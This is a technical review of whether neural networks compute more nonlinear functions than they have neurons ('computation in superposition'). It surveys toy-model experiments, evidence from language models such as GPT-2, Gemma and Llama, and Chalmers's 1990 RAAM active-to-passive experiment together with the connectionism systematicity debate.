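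The calculation also suggests why mixing helps. With mixing, the correct vectors for positive features are the columns of I + M, where I is the identity matrix. This matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a network that handles only the 50 most stretched directions loses less by neglecting the rest than it would without mixing. Bhagat and colleagues found that the weights of the trained neurons lie mostly within these 50 directions. They also set a network's weights by hand, using only a factorisation of M. This network beat the baseline over a range of mixing strengths but didn't match the trained network, whose weights they could not fully explain.

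Equal performance across all features, which made the trained network look convincing, is not enough to show computation in superposition. The network also has to outperform the alternatives on a target that consists only of the functions in question.

### Fourth-power error

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim met this condition by removing the residual connection, which leaves the plain ReLUs as the target. (Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers in this dispute.) With squared error, their network learned 50 of the 100 features and ignored the rest. They then trained the same network again using the average fourth power of the error as the loss, with two features active on average, and it learned all 100 features about equally well. Its fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that computes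 half the features perfectly.

They also tried a stronger baseline that Bhagat and colleagues had found in networks trained on frequently active features. It computes half the features and adds a constant offset to the outputs of the others, which lowers its average error. The offset hardly helped on these sparse inputs, and the baseline's loss was still 26 times that of the trained network.

The other exponents tested above 2 spread the error across features about as evenly as the fourth power did. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured unevenness by dividing the error's standard deviation across features by its mean. With squared error this ratio was 0.999. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it hardly varied between training runs.

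The network does this by giving each feature a codeword, a set of five to seven of the 50 neurons to which the feature has large positive weights, averaging 0.34. The feature's weights to the other neurons are small and negative, averaging −0.02. Each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords, so the features use the neurons almost evenly. When a feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword switch on and the small negative weights keep the others off. The output weights are close to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that best undoes them.

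To test this account, they ran a codeword swap. For every pair of features with codewords of the same length, they took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons of the other's codeword. The largest output then belonged to the second feature in every case, or in 99.9% of cases in a version of the network with embedded inputs. This confirms that the network identifies a feature by which neurons are active rather than by their exact activations. However, the weights within codewords are fairly similar, so the transplanted activations resembled those that the second feature would have produced itself, which made the test easier to pass. The result also leaves open whether the features are parts of the mechanism.

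The network doesn't compute the ReLUs accurately. When a single feature is active, its output is only about 81% of the correct value, and some of its signal leaks into other outputs. For a feature with the value 1, the dimension argument implies that the squares of the other 99 outputs add up to at least 0.66, so each of those outputs is at least about 0.08 if the leak is spread evenly. The total squared error is then at least 0.69, so computing in superposition does worse by this measure than ignoring half of the features, which gives an average error of 0.5.

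A later layer might still work better with a usable, modestly noisy signal for each of the 100 features than with 50 perfect signals and nothing about the rest. Raising the exponent of the loss brings it closer to measuring only the largest error, which is also what ε-linear representation limits in the universal AND theorem. Squared error doesn't limit the largest error in this way, so when a network trained on it fails to compute in superposition, the cause may be the loss rather than an inability to do so.

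### How much of the solution is understood

Three numbers and the list of codewords describe most of the trained network. One number replaces all the weights inside codewords, a second replaces all the weights outside them, and the third scales the pseudoinverse that produces the outputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted these numbers and got a loss only 1.13 times that of the trained network. They then changed one component at a time.

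| Codewords | Input weights | Output weights | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | two values | pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained | two values | trained | 1.06 |
| Trained | fitted individually | pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Random | two values | pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | two values | pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Evenly shared, overlaps reduced | two values | pseudoinverse | 1.12 |

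The last row uses designed codewords of five neurons each, with every neuron in the same number of codewords. These work as well as the trained codewords, so the exact choice doesn't matter much as long as the codewords use all neurons about equally and no two overlap much.

The remaining difference comes from the exact sizes of the weights. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation inside codewords. But the weights varied almost as much when the researchers fitted them individually to the designed codewords, where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. The researchers don't know why this variation improves the result.

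The network has more nonlinear functions to compute than neurons, so it meets the usual definition of computation in superposition. It doesn't meet the stricter ones, because each input arrives separately and there is only one layer. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also compressed the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions before they reached the neurons, the unevenness ratio rose from 0.03 to 0.20, still far below 0.999. With 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the ratio was 0.06. They didn't check these networks for codewords, so the evidence for superposed inputs is weaker.

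### Trained and untrained codes

The codewords look like the random ones that Hänni and colleagues use for universal AND, which raises the question of how much training adds to random weights. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* examines this in 400 small networks, most of them trained on the same ReLU task with at least twice as many features as neurons. For each network, it calculates a frontier for the number of active features. Below the frontier, thresholding some weighted sum of the neurons' inputs is enough to determine whether any given feature is on, whatever the values of the others. The table gives the averages for networks with two features per neuron.

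| Neurons | Squared error | Fourth-power error | Untrained random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

The networks trained with squared error fail as soon as two features are active, because the features they ignore have almost no weight. Networks trained with the fourth power of the error do better than random weights at every size, but their advantage shrinks from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. Networks of all sizes were trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones might have needed more.

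Training only the output weights on top of a frozen random first layer didn't raise the frontier, because the frontier depends only on the first layer. The comparison still confirms that training improves the codewords themselves. But random weights already provide much of the network's ability to keep features apart, just as a random layer makes every AND readable.

The frontier is a worst case, and it describes what a weighted sum could recover before the neurons apply their ReLUs. It doesn't measure how well the network performs its task.

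### All the ANDs of 100 inputs

Universal AND requires the network to combine features, unlike the ReLU task, where each function has its own input. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, with exactly three inputs on at a time. The main network had 1,000 neurons, and others had between 20 and 10,000.

At this sparsity the networks learned the task even with very few neurons, though with larger errors. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no apparent pattern to which inputs got which value. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. The table shows their activations with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on.

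| Inputs that are on | Both weights positive | First positive, second negative | First negative, second positive | Both weights negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the two classes whose weights have the same sign, subtract the other two and multiply by 4, we get 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The random-layer construction of Hänni and colleagues reads ANDs in the same way, so the trained network resembles it much more than their sparse construction. Every neuron contributes to every AND, even when the layer has enough neurons to give each pair its own.

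The solution needs sparse inputs. With ten or more of the 100 inputs on, and especially when there were no more neurons than inputs, some networks output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which a weighted sum could compute without any neurons. In others, the first layer stayed at its random starting values and the network relied on the read-offs.

Newgas didn't need a fourth power to get this result because the loss already discounted small errors in another way. When three inputs are on, three ANDs are true, 291 have one input on and 4,656 have neither input on. Newgas weighted the errors so that the three groups counted equally. An error on a true AND therefore counted 97 times as much as an error on an AND with one input on, and 1,552 times as much as an error on an AND with both off.

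Without the weighting, squared error would again give sharing neurons no advantage in the simplest case. If exactly two inputs are on, each of the 4,950 possible pairs makes one AND true. By the dimension argument, 1,000 neurons can then hardly do better than computing 1,000 of the ANDs exactly and ignoring the others. The weighting changes this because it penalizes slight errors on thousands of false ANDs lightly compared with missing a true one.

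### Networks with a single output

Adler and colleagues looked for codewords in networks with a single yes-or-no output. In their main example, 16 neurons learn whether at least one of eight ANDs is true, and each of the 16 inputs belongs to exactly one AND. The raw weights look disordered, but the two inputs of each AND have almost identical weights into the neurons whose output weight is positive. The AND of inputs 3 and 11, for instance, has positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the AND of inputs 9 and 13 has them on neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. These neurons also have strongly negative biases, so one input alone doesn't switch them on.

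These are the output channels of Adler and Shavit's construction, learned by ordinary training. The trained network also has neurons with negative output weights, which the simple construction lacks. In these neurons, the two inputs of an AND tend to have weights of opposite sign, so they cancel when both are on. For example, when inputs 3 and 4 are on, they produce a weak false signal because their channels share neurons 0 and 4. Neuron 3 offsets that signal because it has positive weights for both inputs and a negative output weight. When inputs 3 and 11 are on, their weights on neuron 3 have opposite signs, so they largely cancel and neuron 3 subtracts little from the output.

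The pattern is regular enough to show which ANDs a network has learned. For each input, Adler and colleagues found the other input whose weights, ignoring signs, correlated most closely with its own. This almost always recovered the complete list of ANDs when the network had enough training examples to learn the task well.

The network in the main example has 16 neurons for eight ANDs, so it isn't computing in superposition. Its codewords overlap even though each AND could have had two neurons to itself. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codewords because there are so many more ways to arrange them than separate ones. They also ran harder tests with 32 inputs, ANDs of four inputs each, and layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Errors on the training examples began to accumulate when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. The tests clearly show that ANDs share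 neurons, but they don't show that these networks can compute many more ANDs than they have neurons without losing accuracy.

A single output also makes it hard to say how many functions a network computes. Suppose a network receives one of eight first names and one of eight last names and has to decide whether they belong to the same famous athlete. Six neurons are enough if the athletes share them. Each athlete gets a different three-digit binary code, and each neuron detects one possible value of one digit by computing ReLU(f + l − 1), where f is 1 if the first name's code has that value and l is 1 if the last name's code does. A matching pair switches on three neurons, and any other pair switches on at most two. With 64 athletes, the same method takes 12 neurons.

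But two neurons are enough for any number of athletes. Each first name gets a different score (1, 2, 3 and so on), and the matching last name gets the negative of that score. For a pair of names whose scores sum to s, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) are both zero only when the names match. These neurons recognise every valid pair without representing any particular athlete, so it would be misleading to say they compute a separate AND for each one. A trained six-neuron network mixed the two methods. Some of its neurons responded to matching names, while others worked in pairs to detect a mismatch, much like the neurons with negative output weights in the network of Adler and colleagues. A good score with few neurons is therefore weak evidence of computation in superposition unless the task requires a separate answer for each function.

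### A learned Bloom filter

In *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a network that does have to give separate answers. It receives a few tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary, each with a random positive strength. Whatever the strengths, it has to assign equal probability to the tokens it received and almost none to any other. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the vector that carries them through the network has dimensions.

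A Bloom filter is a standard way for a program to record which items belong to a set. The program keeps a row of bits, all initially 0, and assigns each possible item a few positions in the row. To add an item, it sets the bits at that item's positions to 1. To check whether an item is in the set, it tests whether the bits at that item's positions are all 1. An item in the set always passes, but an item outside it can also pass if adding other items has already set all its bits to 1. With 128 bits, ten positions per item and four items in the set, about 36 bits are 1. The chance that an item outside the set passes is then about one in a million, so with 10,000 possible items, roughly one set in 100 produces a false match.

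Gibson first describes how a network could work this way. Each token adds its strength to the positions in its codeword, so positions that several tokens share, or that belong to a strong token, receive larger values. The hidden neurons then reduce these values to the same level, so each position shows only whether any token uses it. The output for each token adds up the values at that token's positions and reaches its maximum only if all of them are on.

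The trained network's weights have the same structure. They fall into two clearly separate groups, and this grouping gives each token a codeword. The output weights use exactly the same codewords. For the inputs that Gibson examined, the hidden layer reduced widely varying values to a narrow range.

The network also makes the same kind of errors as a Bloom filter. On most inputs, it splits the probability almost equally between the correct tokens, but occasionally it includes one extra token at about the same probability. In the example Gibson shows, the codewords of the correct tokens completely cover the extra token's codeword, and tokens with just one position uncovered receive noticeable but smaller probabilities. Contrary to the usual advice on interference, overlap between the active codewords within a single input helps, because they then switch on fewer positions and leave less room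 for a false match.

Gibson's account is incomplete. The calculation from the codewords predicts a large gap between correct tokens and near misses, but it underestimates how well the network performs and doesn't explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal. The weights inside codewords also vary, as they do in the ReLU network.

Gibson's loss compares the network's probabilities with the correct ones using KL divergence. It barely penalises small differences among the scores of wrong tokens, as long as those scores are all far below the scores of correct tokens. The network can therefore tolerate interference across most of the vocabulary, provided that the interference rarely raises a wrong token's score to the level of a correct one's.

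### Sparse and dense codes

The loss strongly influences whether features share neurons, but it doesn't determine how many neurons each feature uses. In the ReLU network trained with the fourth power, a feature has large weights to about 11% of the neurons, whereas every input in the universal AND network has a substantial weight to every neuron.

The ReLU task gives a reason for sparse, mostly positive weights. Its features can be negative, in which case their outputs should be zero. If a feature had many large negative weights, a negative value would switch on the corresponding neurons and disturb other outputs. Positive weights keep those neurons off. The inputs of the AND task are never negative, so large negative weights don't have this drawback. They also help, because the read-off needs neurons that give the two inputs weights of opposite sign. A Bloom filter needs sparse codewords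 for a different reason. If each token used half of the positions, four tokens would switch on about 94% of them, and false matches would be common.

Dense weights also make the read-offs for universal AND less noisy when few inputs are on. Newgas gives another reason to expect training to produce them, because training included weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This penalty is smaller for many small weights than for a few large ones. For example, a read-off that averages 100 neurons has a hundredth of the penalty of one that relies on a single neuron. Weight decay can't be enough to produce dense weights, though, because Gibson's network learned sparse codewords with AdamW, which normally includes it.

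These experiments differ in task, loss, training method and number of neurons per feature, so comparing them can't isolate what makes a code sparse or dense. They are also too small to test the proven version of the sparse universal AND construction. With m = 100 inputs and d = 1,000 neurons, its connection probability of log²m/√d is about 0.67 using natural logarithms and greater than 1 using base-2 logarithms. The construction would itself be dense at this size, so we can't infer from Newgas's result which solution a much wider layer would learn.

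## Is there evidence of it in language models?

No experiment has clearly shown a layer of a large language model computing more functions than it has neurons. To show this, researchers would have to find functions that share neurons, show that these functions outnumber the neurons, and demonstrate that later layers use the results. There is good evidence of shared neurons and, separately, of computed values that later layers use. Nobody has counted the functions, because nobody has a list of the ones a language model computes. Even storage in superposition is unproven in large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still calls it a hypothesis.

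A language model splits text into tokens and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to this vector. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks contain the neurons, which work much like those in the small networks.

### Word pairs

The earliest direct evidence comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, in which Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons in the Pythia family of language models that detect two-word compounds. They tested 21 compounds, such as "social security". Detecting "social security" is an AND, because the previous token has to be "social" and the current one "security".

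Many single neurons seemed to detect a compound almost perfectly when the researchers compared it only with pairs that share one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but 16 of its 20 strongest responses in a very large sample were to a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". But adding the activations of three such neurons from the same layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Together the three neurons act as a codeword for the phrase, and their sum reads it out in the same way as in the universal AND construction.

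Word pairs suit superposition because they are extremely sparse. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, but only one can end at any given token. Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in early layers tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, as shared AND neurons do.

A group of neurons can predict a feature better than any single neuron even when features don't share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe that could recognise living female soccer players from three neurons, each detecting one of the three properties. This explanation is less likely for "social security", because the word-pair neurons also respond to unrelated things. But 21 pairs are far fewer than the thousands of neurons in a layer. The researchers also added up the three activations themselves and didn't test whether a later layer does the same.

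### Readable functions and used functions

Marks (2024) reported a stranger result in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* The experiment used statements such as "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy." Each began with "Alice" or "Bob", and some contained "not". Marks trained probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to labelled examples, on the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B. The probes detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although this exclusive or (XOR) has no obvious use. A weighted sum of the two features alone gets at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%, so the model must have combined them nonlinearly.

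When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than 75%, which suggests training matters. The effect may not be general, though. One commenter who tried a similar test on another model got no higher than 75%, and another found that a probe on Pythia-70m exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training.

The discussion under the post suggests how a model could make an XOR readable without computing it for any purpose. Suppose feature 1 alone adds φ₁ to the activations and feature 2 alone adds φ₂. If some neurons respond to both features and saturate when both are present, the pair adds φ₁ + φ₂ + δ instead, where δ is a small but consistent difference. Reading along δ gives the AND, and with it the XOR. In this case δ is interference that later layers may leave unused or suppress, but a probe can amplify it and get an almost perfect reading.

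The random-layer theorem is another reason for this caution. A layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable, so Shi and colleagues conclude that a successful AND probe may only be detecting functions available in random activations. Marks's shuffled model doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem, because the theorem's read-offs are constructed from the layer's weights, while Marks had to learn one in 5,120 dimensions from about 2,400 training statements.

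To test whether later layers use a function, researchers have to change its value without changing its inputs. For the AND of features 1 and 2, they could take a text with only feature 1 and add a vector to the model's activations that raises the AND's read-off from 0 to 1 but leaves the read-offs of both features unchanged. If later layers use the AND, the model should behave as if both features were present wherever its behaviour depends on the combination. Removing the AND from a text with both features should have the opposite effect. Equally large changes in random directions, or to other ANDs, should have much less effect. With "social security", for example, researchers could remove the signal for the pair, keep the signal for each word, and check whether the model stops expecting words like "benefits".

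Success with one AND would show only that the model uses that AND. To show computation in superposition, the experiment would have to work for more functions than the layer has neurons, and changing each function would have to affect mainly the behaviour that depends on it. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a later layer might compute the function again. The size of the change matters too, since a large one can produce activations that never occur in normal use.

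### Plateaus in GPT-2

Other researchers have looked for error correction, which a deep network needs if it computes in superposition. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately. Real activations therefore seem to lie on plateaus where small errors have little effect.

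They also found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than moving it in a random direction. This would make sense if error correction removes small amounts of noise spread over many features but lets through a large change in a few. Heimersheim later became less confident in this finding, after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that a better choice of random directions might explain much of the difference.

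Plateaus don't require superposition. A commenter on the original post argued that any model that handles normal text correctly has to ignore small variations in it, whether or not its features overlap. Heimersheim agreed that the results don't distinguish the two cases, but said the model must still suppress those variations somehow.

The neurons seem to provide it. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, gradually changed an activation in GPT-2 Large from its value on one text to its value on another. The plateaus became flatter and their edges sharper with each layer. Holding the outputs of the MLP blocks constant removed the plateaus completely, while holding those of the attention blocks constant had little effect.

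It is less clear that the plateaus are related to the features researchers extract, which are usually taken to be the directions of sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from these directions lack the plateaus found around real activations.

### Feature-specific error correction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, developed a sharper test. If a network protects its features from interference, a change along one feature direction should have more effect than an equally large change split between two. They model the response to a change v as

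R(v) = F(Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|ᵖ),

where the fᵢ are feature directions, the wᵢ are their sensitivities and F is some function of the total. The exponent p is their diagnostic.

Suppose a change of size 1 along either of two directions at right angles is just enough to leave the plateau. An even mixture of size r has a component of r/√2 along each direction, so it leaves the plateau when 2(r/√2)ᵖ = 1, which gives r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p). If p is 2, the mixture also leaves at size 1, so the pure directions have no special status. If p is 3, it leaves at 1.12, and as p grows, the required size approaches 1.41.

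An exponent of 2 would be a problem for superposition because the response would then be a quadratic function of the change, and a quadratic function in d dimensions can't single out more than d directions. A network with more features than dimensions would need a higher exponent to single them all out.

The main experiment changed the residual stream at layer 2 of the language model Gemma-2-9B and measured the effect near the end of the model. It used 33 "contrastive" directions, which are differences between average activations on matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These covered 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The experiment also tested autoencoder directions and directions from MELBO, an algorithm that searches for changes with large effects on later layers. The controls included differences between activations on unrelated texts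 and principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

| Directions | Average exponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Autoencoder, most active | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The contrastive result held in five other language models and with other layers, texts and measures of the response. The average exponent was always between 2.24 and 2.63. The exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0 as the researchers rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones.

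The exponent also adjusts for differences in how sensitive the model is to the pure directions. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) reported an earlier experiment in which changes along autoencoder directions had to be much larger than changes along contrastive ones to have an effect. The new test compares each mixture with its own two pure directions, so autoencoder directions can have a high exponent even if the model isn't very sensitive to them.

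Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the method on an artificial network in which 1,024 neurons remove noise from between 4,096 and 16,384 known features. The true feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. The values for language models may therefore be low because the contrastive directions are only approximately right. The artificial network has random weights with two fitted scaling factors and an unusual activation function, so its exact exponents shouldn't be taken as predictions for language models.

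The effect in language models is consistent but small. By the formula above, an exponent of 2.42 means that an even mixture needs to be only about 6% larger than a pure change. The interval for MELBO directions also overlaps the intervals for all three controls.

A high exponent doesn't show that neurons are shared, because the exponent would also be above 2 if every feature had its own neuron and each neuron didn't respond to small inputs. The 33 contrastive directions are far fewer than the model's 3,584 dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show that the model favours more directions than it has dimensions. The researchers acknowledge in a post about the study that they can't directly show computation in superposition. When they searched for directions with high exponents, some of those they found didn't otherwise behave like features. They also suggest that activations may instead lie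 near a curved surface, and that the network may push disturbed ones back towards it without correcting individual features.

### Small circuits of neurons

Some recent results seem to point the other way, because they explain behaviours with few neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved the behaviour almost perfectly. Replacing only those 200 removed nearly all of the contribution that the model's neurons made to it.

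This result came from measuring activations inside the MLP blocks, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Measuring the blocks' outputs, which mix the neurons, gave circuits about 100 times larger. With an improved ranking method, individual neurons did as well as autoencoder directions.

A behaviour can have a small circuit even if other behaviours use the same neurons. In the network from *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, each feature relies mainly on a few neurons that it shares with other features, so tracing one feature would turn up a small circuit. The same could be true of a model as large as Llama. If a million behaviours each used 200 randomly chosen neurons in Llama, about 436 behaviours would use each neuron, but only about 1 in 12 pairs of behaviours would share a neuron.

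The method of Arora and colleagues would also tend to miss such sharing, because it uses sets of similar sentences that seldom involve a neuron's other functions. The result is harder to reconcile with a dense code like the one small networks learned for universal AND, where every neuron contributes to every function. It therefore favours either small codewords or dedicated neurons for verb agreement. Researchers could distinguish between these by tracing many unrelated behaviours and checking how often the same neurons recur.

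### Computed values that later layers use

Arora and colleagues also provide evidence that Llama uses what its neurons represent. When Llama has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons represent intermediate steps, such as finding the state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

Two other studies from 2026 tested arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* identified neurons that matter for arithmetic whether the problem is written in symbols, words or computer code. Within the later MLP blocks, keeping only 100 to 500 of these neurons per layer preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction. Disabling them quickly damaged performance, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. The model clearly uses these neurons, but solving the same problem in three formats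 may involve only one function, so this isn't evidence that the neurons compute many functions.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) comes closer to the experiment that would distinguish a function the model uses from one that can merely be read from its activations. In one case, it identifies a code for the sum of the two digits in a column that the codes for the individual digits don't account for. Removing this code lowered accuracy by 35.5 percentage points, and replacing activations with those from another input (patching) also affected the output. This is good evidence that the model uses a computed value as well as its inputs, but only for one function.

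Autoencoders produce much longer lists of candidates, but researchers choose how many directions an autoencoder has, so the length of the list isn't a count of the model's features. The directions do reflect something the model has learned. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* compared ten autoencoders trained on a small language model with ten trained on a copy with random weights, and the directions from the trained model had more unavoidable interference at every layer. This comparison measures how well linear read-offs can separate stored features, but it doesn't test whether the neurons compute new functions from them. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so a direct demonstration of computation in superposition there would have to identify at least 14,337 different nonlinear functions and show that later layers use each one.

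## Did earlier connectionist networks operate on compressed representations directly?

In 1990 the philosopher David Chalmers trained one network to pack whole sentences into lists of 13 numbers, and another to turn the list for an active sentence into the list for its passive form. The second network never output the individual words, and Chalmers concluded that it worked on the compressed sentence directly. Imre Balogh later showed that the lists kept the words mostly separate, so the experiment is weaker evidence of computation on compressed representations than it first seemed.

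### Packing a sentence into 13 numbers

Chalmers took the design of the packing network from Pollack (1988), in *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory*. A recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, has an encoder and a decoder. In Chalmers's version, the encoder takes three vectors of 13 numbers each and turns them into a single vector h of 13 numbers,

h = σ(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ + b),

where σ squeezes each total into the range from 0 to 1. The decoder tries to rebuild the three original vectors from h, and training adjusts both halves until it succeeds.

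Because h is the same length as each input, the encoder can take it as an input in a later step. "John loves Michael" needs one step because it has three words, each with a fixed vector. "Michael is loved by John" needs three. The encoder first packs "is", "loved" and an empty symbol into one vector, then packs "by", "John" and an empty symbol into another, and finally combines these two vectors with the one for "Michael". The decoder reverses the process, unpacking vectors until only words are left. In principle a tree of any depth fits into 13 numbers, but each step loses some accuracy, which limits the size of the trees a real network can recover.

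For an active sentence, the encoder adds up one contribution from each word before applying σ. The total is therefore a sum of directions for features such as "the subject is John".

### From active to passive

Chalmers first reported the experiment in *Syntactic Transformations on Distributed Representations* (1990) and described it again in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993). Five choices each for the subject, verb and object gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. The RAAM learned to encode and decode all 250. The transforming network had 13 inputs, 13 hidden neurons and 13 outputs. Chalmers trained it on the codes of 75 active sentences and their passives, and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive. Training from passive to active worked equally well.

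A network that had only memorised the 75 pairs would have done no better than chance on the other 50, so this one had learned something general. But the test was fairly easy. Each word appeared in each position in about 15 of the 75 training sentences, so only the combinations were new. The RAAM had also been trained on every test sentence. When Chalmers trained it on only a sample, it was less successful with the rest. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to the vectors Chalmers chose for the words and reports perfect generalisation on the same sentences. In a similar experiment by Blank, Meeden and Marshall, the transforming networks got all four test sentences right when the encoder had been trained on them, and three out of four when it hadn't.

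Turning a sentence into its passive only rearranges information, so, like the swap of two features in Adler and Shavit's construction, it doesn't require a nonlinear function of the words. If the codes were sums of one vector per position, the 125 active sentences would span at most 13 dimensions, because the 15 word-and-position vectors lose two degrees of freedom when every position has exactly one word. The codes of 13 suitable sentences would then determine a matrix that worked for all 125. The function σ makes the real codes more complicated, but perfect generalisation from 75 sentences still isn't very surprising.

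### Must a constituent be present to have an effect?

The experiment contributed to a dispute about connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by supposing that thoughts are built from reusable symbols, as sentences are built from words. A network with one unit per concept would activate the same three units for both thoughts, so it couldn't represent the difference between them. They held that spreading each concept over several units wouldn't help, and that a network could be systematic only by implementing a traditional, "classical" symbol system.

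Chalmers objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against networks makes no exception for networks that implement classical systems, so it would show that those can't be systematic either. He thought they wrongly assumed that each concept always has the same group of units to itself. In a RAAM, by contrast, a word's contribution to the code depends on its position in the sentence.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, made the requirement stricter. They held that a constituent can have effects only if it is present whenever the whole is, just as every written copy of "John loves Michael" contains a copy of "Michael" that a reader or a machine can respond to. On their view, if a vector can only be analysed into constituents, nothing in the system responds to those constituents.

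Timothy van Gelder replied in 1990 that a code can be compositional without containing its constituents. It only needs reliable, general procedures for building the whole from its constituents and for recovering them. For example, suppose we number the names John 1 and Michael 2, and the verbs "loves" 1 and "sees" 2. We can then encode "John loves Michael" by using the words' numbers as exponents of the first three primes, which gives 2¹ × 3¹ × 5² = 150. Factorising 150 recovers all three words, although none of its digits stands for any of them.

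Some operations on this code can be done without factoring the number. Multiplying by 3 changes "loves" to "sees" whatever the names are. But no single multiplier swaps the names in every sentence, because swapping them turns 150 into 60 and 60 into 150. Whether a system can operate directly on a compressed code therefore depends on both the code and the task.

Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, accepted that such codes have no symbolic parts but compared them to abbreviations, which save memory but have to be expanded before a system can reason with them. Lormand argued that a system connecting one abbreviation directly to another would need separate information about every case and could not apply a general rule. Chalmers's transforming network counts against this claim, because it handled 50 new sentences with no separate expansion step. Lormand's argument fits arbitrary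 abbreviations better than it fits a RAAM, which tends to give related sentences related codes.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that connectionists needed to explain "how systematicity could be necessary" and not just possible. Someone who can wire a network to represent both "John loves Michael" and "Michael loves John" could also wire it to represent only one of them. Chalmers answered that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He thought the relevant question was whether normal development reliably produces a systematic network, and he admitted that connectionists had no account of this. Hadley points out that if the objection is sound, it probably rules out every connectionist system of the time. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Niklasson and van Gelder wrote that they knew of no major defender of the classical view who had conceded the point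 in print.

### How compressed were the codes?

The RAAM did not need superposition in the current sense, because 13 numbers are ample for these sentences. Four units can distinguish the five words possible in each position if four of the words have a unit each and the fifth leaves all four units off. Three positions then take 12 units, and the thirteenth can show whether the sentence is active or passive. A weighted sum with a constant could read off every word without interference.

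The trained codes were fairly similar to this. *Exploiting Holistic Computation* (Hammerton, 1998) describes how Balogh set the units of the code to zero one at a time and decoded the result. Different units affected different words, whereas each unit should have mattered about equally to every word if every word had been spread over all 13 units. Separate groups of units identified the word in each position, with some overlap for a couple of units, and one further unit marked the sentence as active or passive. Balogh could change a sentence by editing its code, much as one edits a classical list.

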